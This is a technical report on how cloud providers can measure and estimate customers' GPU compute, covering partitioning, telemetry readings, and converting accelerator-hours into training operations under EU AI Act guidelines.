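Some slices may be unusable because of where the existing partitions sit, even if the provider has customers waiting. *Optimal Workload Placement on Multi-Instance GPUs* (Turkkan, Arora and colleagues, IBM Research, 2024) explains how this happens. A 3g partition uses three compute slices and can go in either half of the chip. In the first half, which has four compute slices, it takes all four memory slices, so the fourth compute slice has no memory and can't be used. The second half has only three compute slices, so none are wasted.

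In one example, three GPUs have 21 compute slices in total. Customers' workloads use 13, six are free, and two are unusable because of how the workloads are placed. The customers' slices add up to less than two GPUs' worth, although the provider has three in service.

The gap doesn't affect the upper limit for any one customer, but it matters to an auditor who compares the provider's stock of GPUs with the total that all its customers rented. If the provider rents out partitions, the rented total will be lower than the stock even when the records are complete, so the auditor shouldn't take the difference as evidence of missing customers. The provider can explain the difference with a record of how each chip was partitioned.

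### What a partition delivers

The number of SMs limits how fast a partition can do arithmetic, but its actual speed also depends on how quickly data reaches the SMs. AWS's *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* warns that compute is not strictly proportional to a partition's size, because memory bandwidth and cache differ between profiles, and advises customers to test their own workload before choosing one. For example, the H100's 1g.20gb profile has 20% of the SMs and a quarter of the memory but, according to NVIDIA's table, only an eighth of the cache.

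Robroek and colleagues measured the effect on an A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory. They trained image-recognition models of several sizes, either one at a time or with two, three or seven sharing the GPU. The shared runs used MIG, MPS or a simpler arrangement in which programs take turns without special management. Their main measure was the time for an epoch, one pass through the training data, and they timed the second epoch because the first tends to be slower.

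A single model took about as long on the 7g partition as on the undivided GPU, so the ten missing SMs made little difference. The smaller partitions gave very different results depending on the model:

- With the smallest workload, training seven models at once under MIG or MPS took only 40–80% longer than training one. Each model therefore ran at 56–71% of the speed it would have had with the GPU to itself. A MIG partition of this size has 13% of the A100's SMs.
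- With small and medium models, two at once took about as long as one alone.
- With the large models, two partitions gave no real advantage over training the models one after the other on the whole GPU. Seven at once was impossible because the memory ran out.

Sharing raised the GPU's total output by up to four times. The gain came from idle capacity, since a small model can't keep all the SMs of an A100 busy. A customer who trains small models on partitions may therefore have much higher utilisation than one who trains the same models on whole GPUs. A provider that applied average utilisation from whole GPUs to partitions would underestimate the operations these customers performed. Large models already keep the whole chip busy, so they run at roughly half the speed on half a GPU.

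MPS was faster than MIG in every combination that Robroek and colleagues tried, by up to 40%. One reason is that MIG partitions are rigid. When a small model finished before the others, its partition stayed empty and the others ran no faster. In another test, they trained an image model beside a recommender system, which picks products or adverts for a user. The recommender needed too much memory for any of the smaller partitions, so they created one 7g partition and split it into two compute instances with shared memory. The recommender hardly used its SMs, but the image model couldn't use them either, and it took 33% longer than it would have alone, compared with 4% longer under MPS. An hourly record of the partitions would show three or four of the seven compute slices assigned to the recommender for the whole run.

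These results are now mostly of historical interest. The image models had between 12 and 59 million parameters, whereas the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion, and the A100 is several generations old. A 2026 talk at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, gives some figures for newer chips. The speaker counted how many videos a GPU could generate in parallel with two versions of the Wan2.2 model, one with 5 billion parameters and one with 14 billion:

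| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| H100 with MIG | 2 | 1 |
| H100 with MPS | 2 to 3 | 1 |
| B200 with MIG | 3 to 4 | 1 to 2 |
| B200 with MPS | 5 | 3 |

This test measures how many jobs fit on the chip, and the jobs generate videos with a trained model, so it doesn't give a conversion rate for training. According to the slides, leftover resources go to waste under MIG, which matches the A100 study's finding that fixed partitions leave capacity unused.

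### Two kinds of isolation

For metering, the main advantage of MIG is *performance isolation*, meaning that one customer's work doesn't slow down or speed up another's. According to NVIDIA, each partition has its own route through the memory system, including its own cache banks and memory controllers, so a neighbour that floods its own cache or memory should have no effect on the others. The A100 study supports this claim, since its medium-sized model took about the same time under MIG whatever ran beside it.

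Performance isolation lets the provider attribute a partition's use to one customer without checking other customers' records. A customer who holds a 1g.10gb partition on an H100 for a 30-day month can use at most 87 accelerator-hours, even if every other partition on the chip is idle. Under the best-effort scheduler for time slicing, a customer with a small share could use up to 720 in the same month. Compute instances inside the same partition are less well isolated, because they share memory and can slow each other down, but each has a fixed number of SMs, which limits its operations just as strictly.

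*Security isolation* means that one customer can't read, infer or damage another's data. NVIDIA and the cloud providers describe MIG as secure enough for customers who don't know each other, but security researchers have shown that partitions of one GPU still share some components through which information can leak. A customer with valuable model weights might therefore prefer to rent whole GPUs. Such a leak doesn't move SMs between partitions, so it would not make the provider's count of accelerator-hours wrong.

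### Virtual machines on a partition

A provider that rents partitions to separate customers usually needs to put each customer in a virtual machine. It can give each virtual machine a *MIG-backed vGPU*, a virtual GPU that runs on a partition. According to NVIDIA, in the basic version the virtual machine has the partition's SMs to itself and runs at the same time as the others on the chip instead of taking turns.

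The names of these products give the number of compute slices after the chip's name, followed by the memory in gigabytes, while the names of time-sliced products give only the memory. In NVIDIA's *Host MIG Provisioning*, the H100-1-10C corresponds to the 1g.10gb profile and the H100-2-20C to the 2g.20gb. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Architecture vGPU Types* follows the same pattern, so a B200X-3-90C is a 3g.90gb partition of a B200. A provider that keeps these names in its records can look up how many SMs each one has.

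NVIDIA has also combined partitioning with time-slicing, so that on the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, several virtual machines can take turns on a single partition. To calculate the most that one virtual machine can use, the provider then needs both the size of the partition and the rule for dividing time within it. If two virtual machines share a partition with a quarter of the chip, each can use at most an eighth of the GPU when its time is fixed at half, but up to the full quarter when it can use time that the other leaves idle. The partition still limits the error, since a virtual machine can never use SMs outside it.

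Time slicing within a MIG partition is a feature of NVIDIA's software for virtual machines. AWS's guide says that time slicing has no effect on a MIG partition, but the guide is about containers in Kubernetes.

### Who divides the GPU

Customers sometimes create the partitions themselves. MIG also works inside a virtual machine with a passed-through GPU, and Scaleway's instructions are for customers who want to divide a GPU they have already rented. The provider bills them for a whole GPU. Switching on MIG may make some SMs unusable, but the provider can still take the whole chip as the upper limit.

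The software that distributes work within a server can report more GPUs than the server physically contains. Kubernetes can list each partition under its profile name. If every GPU on a machine uses the same profile, it can also list the partitions as GPUs, so that customers don't have to change their configuration files. In an example from AWS, Kubernetes reports 24 GPUs on a server with eight A100s, each divided into three 2g.10gb partitions. The 24 partitions together have 672 SMs, 78% of the 864 on the eight chips. If the administrator chose the smallest profile instead, the eight chips would appear as 56 GPUs.

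## What can a cloud provider read about a customer's GPU use?

A provider that knows the size of a customer's GPU or partition and the hours rented can calculate the most work the customer could have done. To estimate how much the customer actually did, it needs *telemetry*, readings of activity, power and network traffic from the running hardware. Providers already collect a lot of telemetry to help them find faults. But the readings that most directly measure arithmetic usually come through software that the customer controls. The most familiar reading, "GPU utilisation", can be 100% while the chip does almost no arithmetic.

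### From the bill to the code

Heim and colleagues sorted the data a provider might use into five categories, based on providers' privacy policies, other public information, and conversations with large and small providers.

| Category | Examples | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Could a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | name, billing address, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
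| Billing | type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster | power, network traffic between servers | Yes | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server | activity of the GPU's processors and memory | Some did | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload | code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

The table runs roughly from the coarsest data to the finest, and also from what nearly every provider has to what almost none has.

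A provider's internal allocation record can be more detailed than the bill. *GCE GPU monitoring guide*, by Google employees abhijithmp and Ketkar, shows the location data Google keeps for one of its GPU machines, which identifies the cluster, the block and sub-block within it, and the physical host. With such a record for every machine, an auditor could check whether a customer's thousands of GPUs were close together on the network, which would suit a large training run, or scattered around the data centre.

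### Network traffic and power

Network meters count bytes. Servers in a large training run keep exchanging intermediate results, so heavy traffic among a group of servers suggests that they are working on the same job. Google Cloud's *Monitor Compute Engine instances and Slurm clusters*, a guide to the readings for five series of GPU machines, lists separate byte counts for traffic within a sub-block, between sub-blocks and between blocks. On the A4X and A4X Max series, Google also counts the bytes through each port of certain network switches and labels each count with its reservation.

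These counts miss data that never reaches the network, such as data that GPUs in the same server exchange over NVLink. Google's guide lists the speed of the NVLink ports but not the number of bytes that cross them. A byte also does not correspond to a fixed number of operations, because developers can divide the same model among servers in ways that need more or less communication.

Power meters can cover a building, a server or a single GPU. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to monitor and control AI chips. A steady load of that size shows that someone is running a large cluster, but a climate simulation could produce the same load. According to Ansari, no published study has measured how often a power-based method would misclassify other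 work as AI training.

A power reading for each GPU is more informative. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, recorded power and activity every minute for four weeks on a university cluster with 208 H100s. Power had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of active SMs and 0.79 with the standard GPU utilisation reading. A provider with only a power reading could therefore make a fair guess at how many SMs were active, but it wouldn't know what they were calculating.

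### What the GPU's counters count

NVIDIA offers two main monitoring tools. The NVIDIA Management Library (NVML) supplies the readings that the nvidia-smi command displays. The Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) is a separate program that also reads hardware counters on the chip.

Their definitions use terms from GPU programming. A *kernel* is a piece of a program that runs on the GPU. The GPU divides the kernel's threads into blocks, assigns each block to an SM, and runs each block's threads in small groups called *warps*. Each SM also has *tensor cores*, circuits that multiply matrices and do most of the arithmetic in training.

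Suppose that a customer rents an H100 and runs a single kernel with 26 blocks for an hour. Each block goes to a different SM, so 26 of the 132 SMs have work and 106 have none. The threads spend nearly all their time waiting for data from memory, and the tensor cores on the 26 SMs are active in only 5% of clock cycles. The main readings would be:

| Reading | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
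| GPU utilisation (NVML) | Share of the time in which at least one kernel was running | 100% |
| SM activity (DCGM) | Share of the time in which an SM had at least one warp, averaged over all SMs | 20% |
| Tensor activity (DCGM) | Share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were active, averaged over all SMs | 1% |

NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines GPU utilisation, and NVIDIA's *Profiling* defines the other two. GPU utilisation is 100% because the kernel never stops, and it would still be 100% if only one SM had work. SM activity accounts for idle SMs, but it counts a warp as active even while the warp is waiting for memory, so it can also greatly overstate how much arithmetic the GPU is doing. NVIDIA considers SM activity of at least 80% necessary, but not sufficient, for effective use of the GPU.

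Of the three, tensor activity best indicates how much training arithmetic a chip is doing. In a test that NVIDIA describes, a program designed to load the tensor cores of an A100 kept tensor activity at about 93%, while the chip's engines were busy 97% of the time. A provider that saw only whether the chip was busy could hardly tell this program from the one in the example, even though this program used the tensor cores over 90 times as often.

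Tensor activity measures the share of time the tensor cores are active, not the number of operations they perform. The A100 in the test had a tensor reading of 93% while performing about 253 trillion FLOP/s, or 81% of its 16-bit peak. Operations per active cycle also depend on the number format. Wassermann and colleagues used newer NVML readings, available since the H100's generation, that separate tensor activity into integer, half-precision and double-precision arithmetic.

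According to an analysis by the research organisation RAND, which Ansari cites, H100s already have counters that track FLOP. Even if they do, a provider that used only DCGM would not get the total from it, because DCGM's profiling readings are shares of time and rates of data transfer, which someone still has to convert into operations.

### Errors in the readings

Wassermann and colleagues noticed that SM activity, which they call SM utilisation, was sometimes higher than GPU utilisation. This should be impossible, since an SM can't be active unless a kernel is running. They traced the problem to the chip's clock, which slows down when the chip is idle. SM activity is measured as a share of clock cycles, while GPU utilisation is a share of time. A busy second contains more cycles than an idle one, so SM activity gives busy periods too much weight.

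In their worked example, kernels ran for 60% of the time and the SM reading was 30%. Dividing 30% by 60% gives 50% SM activity while the kernels ran, which the researchers lowered to 44% after allowing for clock speed. They also compared their readings with those of a detailed profiling tool on several scientific programs. The raw SM reading differed from the tool's by 28 percentage points on average, and correcting for idle time and clock speed reduced the difference to about 2 points.

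Some GPUs can't collect all of DCGM's readings at once. On the T4, for instance, DCGM must alternate between certain groups of counters and estimate each reading from samples. If the operator requests readings too often, some come back as zero. DCGM can also conflict with the tools that developers use to find out why a program is slow, so NVIDIA recommends pausing DCGM's collection while such a tool runs. The readings are then blank for every GPU that the same DCGM service monitors, so a gap in the record isn't in itself evidence of evasion.

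### Reading a GPU that the customer controls

DCGM and NVML work through the GPU's driver. On bare metal and under pass-through, that driver runs in the customer's operating system, so the usual way to collect the readings is to install a small program there, called an *agent*, that sends them out. This is known as *in-band* collection. AWS's *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics* describes such a setup, which requires AWS's agent and an NVIDIA driver inside the rented machine. Google Cloud recommends its own agent for the same purpose, and NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* describes one for NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring service.

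The provider can measure some things without an agent. For example, AWS records the share of physical CPU time that it uses to run each rented machine, but this gives little idea of what the GPUs are doing.

*Out-of-band* collection bypasses the customer's operating system. Servers contain a *baseboard management controller*, a small separate computer through which administrators monitor and control the hardware. NVIDIA's *Redfish API* explains how the company's power-management software uses this controller to collect power and performance readings from its DGX servers. NVIDIA's *Collateral References* lists a specification for out-of-band management of eight-GPU boards of the H100 generation.

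Google collects GPU readings out-of-band on a large scale. According to abhijithmp and Ketkar, it does this at the infrastructure layer, separately from any data sent by agents inside the guest. The readings include each GPU's power, temperature, SM utilisation and the number of seconds it was busy. Google provides them for reserved machines in five series, from A3 Mega to A4X Max, including both virtual machines and bare-metal machines with supported GPUs. It doesn't provide them for spot machines, which customers rent at a discount and Google may take back.

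The earlier point that a host's monitoring tools can't track a passed-through GPU applies to its ordinary tools, which need the driver. A provider may have another way to get readings from the board. Google's guides don't specify how it attaches these GPUs to virtual machines or which hardware carries the readings. They show that a provider can get activity readings without an agent, but not that every provider with passed-through GPUs can.

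Google's out-of-band readings are also less detailed than those DCGM can provide inside the guest. Busy time is similar to GPU utilisation, so it would be a full hour for the kernel on 26 SMs. Google Cloud explains SM utilisation only by saying that a value above zero means the SMs are in use. The guide lists no reading of tensor activity.

### Reading a shared GPU

With vGPUs, unlike with pass-through, the provider runs its own driver on the host, beneath the drivers in the guests. But NVIDIA doesn't support DCGM on a vGPU host or inside the guests, whether the vGPUs are time-sliced or run on MIG partitions, and it warns that readings may be missing or zero. A zero in such a host's records therefore doesn't show that the GPU was idle.

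Under time slicing, NVIDIA's scheduler can still log how long each vGPU has run, so the provider can work out each tenant's share of the chip's time, but not its share of the SM or tensor activity. Even if DCGM worked on these hosts, a reading for the whole chip would be hard to divide among tenants. DCGM's shortest interval is a tenth of a second, which covers 48 turns at the longer of the two default turn lengths, so each reading would mix the work of all the busy tenants.

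The provider can get the most detail when it runs the host and gives customers MIG partitions without vGPUs, for example to run containers. DCGM then reports activity for each partition as well as for the whole chip. In an example from NVIDIA, an A100 has two partitions of 42 SMs, each 98.6% active. DCGM reports 84.5% for the whole GPU, because the partitions have 84 of the 98 SMs available in MIG mode. The same activity is about 77% when measured against all 108 SMs on the chip, so a provider that applied the 84.5% to the peak speed of an undivided A100 would overstate the use by a tenth.

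Readings for partitions can also be plainly wrong. In a 2024 post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *DCGM_FI_PROF_SM_ACTIVE is showing a value higher than 100% for MIG devices*, a user reports such an impossible value on an A100 with partitions of 42 and 56 SMs. This is only one user's report, but a provider should check for values above 100% before adding up its readings.

The nvidia-smi output in the same forum post, taken in MIG mode, gives one power figure for the whole board, 85 watts out of a possible 400, and none for the partitions. AWS likewise defines its power reading as the draw of the entire board. A provider could divide the power among partitions in proportion to their SM activity, but the result couldn't serve as an independent check on the activity readings because it would be calculated from them. The provider would also need a rule for dividing the board's idle power. In the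 forum example, the board was drawing 85 watts with almost none of its memory in use.

### Comparing the arrangements

The table covers what a provider can read without an agent in the customer's system.

| Arrangement | Who controls the driver | GPU activity the provider can read | Can it attribute activity to a tenant? | Can it attribute power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare metal | Customer | Only out-of-band readings, such as Google's busy time and SM utilisation | Yes, the server has one tenant | Yes, for the whole server |
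| Pass-through | Customer, in the guest | None with the host's ordinary tools, possibly some out-of-band | Yes, each GPU has one tenant | Yes for a GPU with its own reading, no for a shared server |
| Time-sliced vGPU | Provider on the host, customer in the guest | Running time from the scheduler, no support for DCGM | Running time only | No |
| MIG-backed vGPU | Provider on the host, customer in the guest | No support for DCGM | Not with DCGM, though each partition has a known tenant | No |
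| MIG on a host the provider runs | Provider | SM and tensor activity from DCGM | Yes, by partition | No, one reading covers the board |

The pass-through row applies when a customer rents a whole GPU and partitions it inside a virtual machine, because the driver and its readings are inside that virtual machine.

A developer planning a large training run would normally rent whole GPUs, on bare metal or through pass-through. Allocation records are clearest for these rentals, but a provider with only its ordinary host tools can't tell how busy the GPUs were. It may have a tensor activity reading for a customer renting a seventh of a GPU but no activity reading for one renting 10,000 GPUs.

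Google's readings show that providers can reduce this gap, including on reserved machines, which are a natural choice for a long run. A provider can tell from these readings that the GPUs were busy, but needs an agent to see how hard the tensor cores worked. According to abhijithmp and Ketkar, Google already sets up DCGM collection in advance on GPU machines in its managed Kubernetes service. A provider could require an agent on any large cluster it rents out, though a customer who controls the operating system could still interfere with it.

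An upper bound on the customer's use requires only the allocated hours and the chips' peak speed. The missing detail matters if that bound exceeds a threshold and the question is whether the customer's actual use did too.

### Code, data and confidential computing

Some monitoring software runs inside the customer's workload. Google's CoMMA library, for example, collects readings from NCCL, the library that training programs on NVIDIA GPUs commonly use to pass data between chips. Google uses these readings to find machines that are slowing down a job and to detect stalled jobs. Recent versions of CoMMA send a regular signal that the job is still running, though the customer can switch the signal off with one setting.

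Google Cloud can also measure productive time, such as the seconds a program spends on forward and backward passes. In a forward pass, the model processes data, and in a backward pass, the computer works out how to adjust the model's parameters. A record of backward passes would be strong evidence of training, but the measurement is available only if the customer sets it up.

A provider can't verify details such as the type of training data without access to the code and data. Heim and colleagues suggested *confidential computing* as a possible solution. It runs a customer's work in a protected part of the hardware that even the machine's owner can't read. They argued that, with further development, it could let a customer prove particular facts about a workload to the provider or a regulator without revealing the rest.

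Confidential computing could also leave the provider with fewer readings for ordinary metering. It wouldn't affect the allocation record, which doesn't depend on observing the workload. A power meter outside the protected area would still work, and the provider could still count the bytes of encrypted network traffic.

Whether the provider can read the GPU's activity counters is less certain. Heim and colleagues warn that some technical metadata could expose details of a customer's data, which gives a chip designer a reason to block detailed counters in a confidential mode. A regulator that wants SM or tensor activity from machines in that mode should therefore get the chip vendor to confirm, for each product and setting, that the host can still read it. If the host can't, the provider has only hours, power, network traffic and any readings that the customer's protected software sends out.

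## How are GPU hours converted into training operations, and how large is the error?

To convert hours into operations, a provider or developer multiplies the number of chips by the time, the chip's peak speed and the utilisation. The provider knows the number of chips and the time almost exactly. Most of the error comes from peak speed and utilisation, and from hours the customer spent on something other than the model in question. Depending on the published figures used, one H100-hour converts to between 1.2 × 10¹⁸ and 7.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

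### Theoretical and empirical estimates

Heim and colleagues call this kind of estimate *compute accounting* and describe two ways of doing it. For a *theoretical* estimate, the provider needs only its billing data and an assumption about average utilisation. For an *empirical* estimate, it replaces the assumption with measurements, such as how busy each accelerator's cores were and for how long. Both use the same formula:

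operations = accelerators × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

This is how the earlier example of 1,000 H100s rented for 30 days came to 8.7 × 10²³ FLOP at 34% utilisation.

The number of training operations is the number of chips multiplied by the running time, the peak speed per chip and the utilisation, and nobody can check a result without knowing all four. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but they don't give the peak speed they used. Their figure implies only about 630 trillion FLOP/s. At 989 trillion FLOP/s, the same chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 38,000 would be enough for 10²⁶. A provider that set its cut-off at 60,000 chips would therefore miss a customer with 40,000 who could pass the threshold in the same time.

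Heim and colleagues list several measurements that empirical estimates could use: counters of the instructions a chip executes, data flow to and from its memory, traffic between chips, and power. Only the instruction counters come close to counting operations. The other measurements need a conversion rate, which depends on the program. If a program performs 200 operations per byte moved to or from memory, a flow of a trillion bytes per second means 200 trillion FLOP/s. Another program might perform 20 per byte, and the provider can't see which one is running. Power doesn't rise in proportion to the work either, although Heim and colleagues suggest that calibrating on a particular device may improve the estimate.

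They treat both kinds of estimate as upper limits, but a theoretical estimate is one only if the provider assumes 100% utilisation. An empirical estimate may include operations from other work, so it is an upper limit on any one workload, provided the readings missed nothing.

The theoretical method has the advantage that an auditor could examine its main input. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists audits of the capacity that cloud companies allocate to customers among the checks the US could introduce within about a year. It classes these audits as novel and rates their effectiveness as medium.

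### The European Commission's two methods

The EU has adopted almost the same formula in its guidance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a company can check whether its model reaches the compute thresholds under the EU AI Act. "Provider" here means the company behind the model, not the cloud company. According to the Commission's overview page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement, which has included the power to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

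In an annex, the European Commission (2025) describes a hardware-based and an architecture-based method for estimating training operations (C). The hardware-based formula is C = N · L · H · U, where N is the number of GPUs, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed and U the average utilisation. If the number of GPUs changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. A developer using several types of GPU averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type.

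With the architecture-based method, the developer calculates operations from the model's design rather than from chip use, multiplying the number of training passes by the operations in each. For some large language models, the Commission accepts the approximation C ≈ 6 · P · D, where C is the number of training operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass (one multiplication and one addition) and about four in the backward pass. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore needs about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

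The shortcut is fairly accurate for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters. For a trillion tokens, it gives 2.43 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while NVIDIA's more detailed count gives 2.65 × 10²⁴, about 9% more. Most of the difference probably comes from the computation that relates each token to the others in the same passage, which the shortcut leaves out. The shortcut applies only to *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 50 billion for each token, using the full trillion would overstate its compute about twentyfold.

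Developers may choose any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions and uncertainties. Because the Commission measures the margin against the reported figure, the true total can be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 times that figure. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. The whole range stays below the threshold only if the reported figure is under about 7.7 × 10²⁴.

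The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025, and its page for them still gave only that date in May 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from 30 July 2026, dates them to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another. The second date is probably a mistake for 18 July 2025. The Commission plans to review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it, so a developer should check for a newer text before relying on the 30% margin.

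### Choosing a utilisation figure

The same H100-hour gives quite different totals at the utilisation figures that appear in the literature:

| Utilisation | Where the figure comes from | FLOP per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | Assumption by Heim and colleagues | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| 38–43% | Meta's results for Llama 3 | 1.4–1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| 50% | Assumption by the European Commission | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 55% | NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 benchmark | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ |
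| 100% | Theoretical ceiling | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |

If utilisation were the only source of error, assuming 34% would keep the estimate within the Commission's margin for any run that actually reached 24–44%. NVIDIA's benchmark is outside that range. Assuming 50% would cover 35–65%, just missing a run at 34%. Assuming about 45% would cover both the benchmark and the 34% run, but would leave little room for other errors.

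One of the Commission's examples shows how large the error from an assumed utilisation figure can be. "Model H" is a language model with 1 billion parameters, which its developer trained for 370,000 hours on H100s. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the shortcut formula, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion training tokens to use that much compute. The annex gives no token count for Model H, and the highest it states for any other model is 36 trillion. With 36 trillion tokens, the shortcut would give 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP and the implied utilisation would be 16%. The chips may have run well below 50% of their peak, or some of the hours may have gone to other work. In either case, the Commission appears to have overestimated this model's compute by a factor of three or more.

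Developers and providers can measure utilisation instead of assuming it, but only if they use the right reading. The Commission defines U as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", and monitoring tools use nearly the same words for the share of time in which the GPU was running anything at all. If a run reached 40% of peak throughput and the developer entered such a tool's reading of 98% into the formula, the reported total would be almost two and a half times the true one.

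The earlier example of a program that keeps 26 of an H100's 132 SMs waiting for data gives an even larger spread. Over one hour, the three common readings lead to these totals:

- 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP from GPU utilisation of 100%
- 7.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP from SM activity of 20%
- 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP from tensor activity of 1%

All three readings are empirical estimates, as Heim and colleagues use the term, and the highest is a hundred times the lowest. Even the tensor reading, the best of the three for training, has to be converted into utilisation. If the ratio from NVIDIA's A100 test (93% tensor activity at 81% of peak speed) held for a training run on an H100, a tensor reading of 40% would mean a utilisation of about 35%. A provider would need to run its own tests for each type of chip and number format.

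### Which peak speed?

The peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s applies to dense 16-bit arithmetic. Developers can also train partly in 8-bit arithmetic, which uses shorter and less precise numbers. On chips that support the shorter format, halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the operations tensor cores can perform per second. An H100 can therefore perform at most about 7.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour in 8-bit arithmetic. 4-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the rate again on newer chips that support it.

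The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't reduce a model's training compute, but the chips finish it in fewer hours. A provider that multiplies those hours by the 16-bit peak can get a "ceiling" below the true total. NVIDIA's benchmark implies 1.36 million H100-hours to train the 405-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. If a developer did the same training in 8-bit arithmetic at exactly twice the speed, it would take 680,000 hours. At the 16-bit peak, those hours give a ceiling of 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the training would have used 2.65 × 10²⁴.

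Training runs may mix number formats, and the average speed depends on whether the developer means half of the operations or half of the time by "half in 8-bit". If half of the operations run in 8-bit, they take half as long as before, so the whole job takes three-quarters of the time and the average speed rises by a third. If the chips spend half of their time on 8-bit arithmetic, the average speed rises by a half. A provider would rarely know either proportion. The readings that Wassermann and colleagues used separate some number formats, but a provider would first have to find out which category includes 8-bit training.

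The provider should calculate an upper bound from the highest dense speed in any format that the customer could have used for training. To make an estimate instead, it needs to know which format the customer used, and the simplest way to find out is to ask the customer.

Sparsity causes a similar error, because NVIDIA's product page gives the H100's sparse peak, which is twice the dense one. A chip running at 396 trillion FLOP/s is at 40% of its dense peak or 20% of its sparse peak, and either percentage gives the right total when used with its own peak. Using 40% with the sparse peak doubles the result, and using 20% with the dense peak halves it. The Commission's formula uses "peak theoretical performance" without specifying dense or sparse, or the number format. Its H100 example uses 989 trillion FLOP/s, the dense 16-bit figure, so a developer who follows the example will avoid the mistake.

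### Work that counts and work that doesn't

Even a perfect count of the operations on a customer's chips would differ from the training compute defined in the EU's rules. For models that may pose systemic risk, the European Commission counts *cumulative* training compute, which generally includes all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. (For other models, it counts only computation that directly contributed to updating the parameters.) The table compares the cumulative definition with what a cloud provider would find in its records if the developer did the work on rented chips.

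| Activity | In the rented accelerator-hours? | In the Commission's cumulative total? |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Yes | Not required |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | Yes | Not required |
| Exploratory experiments | Yes | Not required |
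| Evaluating the finished model | Yes | Not required |
| Training a separate reward model, or a parent model whose outputs teach the new one | Yes | Not required |
| Leaving the chips idle | Yes | No |
| Earlier training, on other hardware, of weights that the developer reuses | No | Yes |

*Recomputation* is the easiest of these to quantify. For the TPU run that *MLSYSIM* cites, a developer that used hardware utilisation instead of model utilisation in the formula would report 25% more operations than the Commission requires. An empirical estimate from tensor activity would include the same excess, because the tensor cores also do the repeated arithmetic.

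*Idle time* causes an error when utilisation measured over one period is applied to another. Suppose a developer rents 1,000 H100s for 100 days, trains for 80 of them at 40% utilisation and leaves the chips idle for the rest. Average utilisation over the rental is 32%, so applying 40% to all 2.4 million accelerator-hours overstates the training operations by 25%, as the recomputation error does. Either error alone would be within the Commission's margin, because the true total would be 20% below the reported one. Both together would put it 36% below, outside the margin.

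Some failed runs are interrupted by a hardware fault, after which the developer usually restarts from the last saved copy of the model and repeats the lost steps. If it saves a copy every hour and has one fault a day, it loses half an hour of work on average, or about 2% of the day. The Commission's list doesn't mention this lost work. Under its general rule the work would seem not to count, because it contributed nothing to the final model, but a 2% difference hardly matters.

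Abandoned experiments can take up much more of the rental. The Commission doesn't count them if they contributed only to what the researchers learned. To apply this rule, a provider would have to know why the developer ran each job, which chip readings can't show. A provider that can't separate the experiments from the final run has to count them all, so its figure will be too high for a developer that experiments a lot.

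Under the rule for synthetic data, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. If the experiment fails and the developer discards everything, it can leave out all of that computation. Generating text needs only the forward pass, about two operations per parameter per token, so a 405-billion-parameter model uses about 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. Training a model of the same size on a tenth of those tokens takes only 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer therefore counts either about 10²⁴ FLOP in total or nothing, depending on whether it uses the data. The provider would bill the same hours for generating the data in both cases.

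*Reused weights* are the only item in the table that makes the provider's figure too low. A developer might train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on its own servers, then rent a cluster and continue training the same weights with another 6 × 10²⁴. The model's cumulative total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the rented hours account for only a little over half of it. Assuming that the rented chips ran at peak speed doesn't correct the error, because the missing operations ran on the developer's own servers.

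### One H100-hour in each arrangement

The maximum number of operations a customer can run depends on how they rent the GPU, even before these other errors are considered. The table below shows figures for a one-hour rental of each product, using dense 16-bit arithmetic. The last column assumes that customers reach 34% of the peak speed of their share of the GPU.

| Product | Ceiling for one customer | Sum of ceilings on a full chip | Estimate for one customer |
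|---|---|---|---|
| Whole H100 | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |
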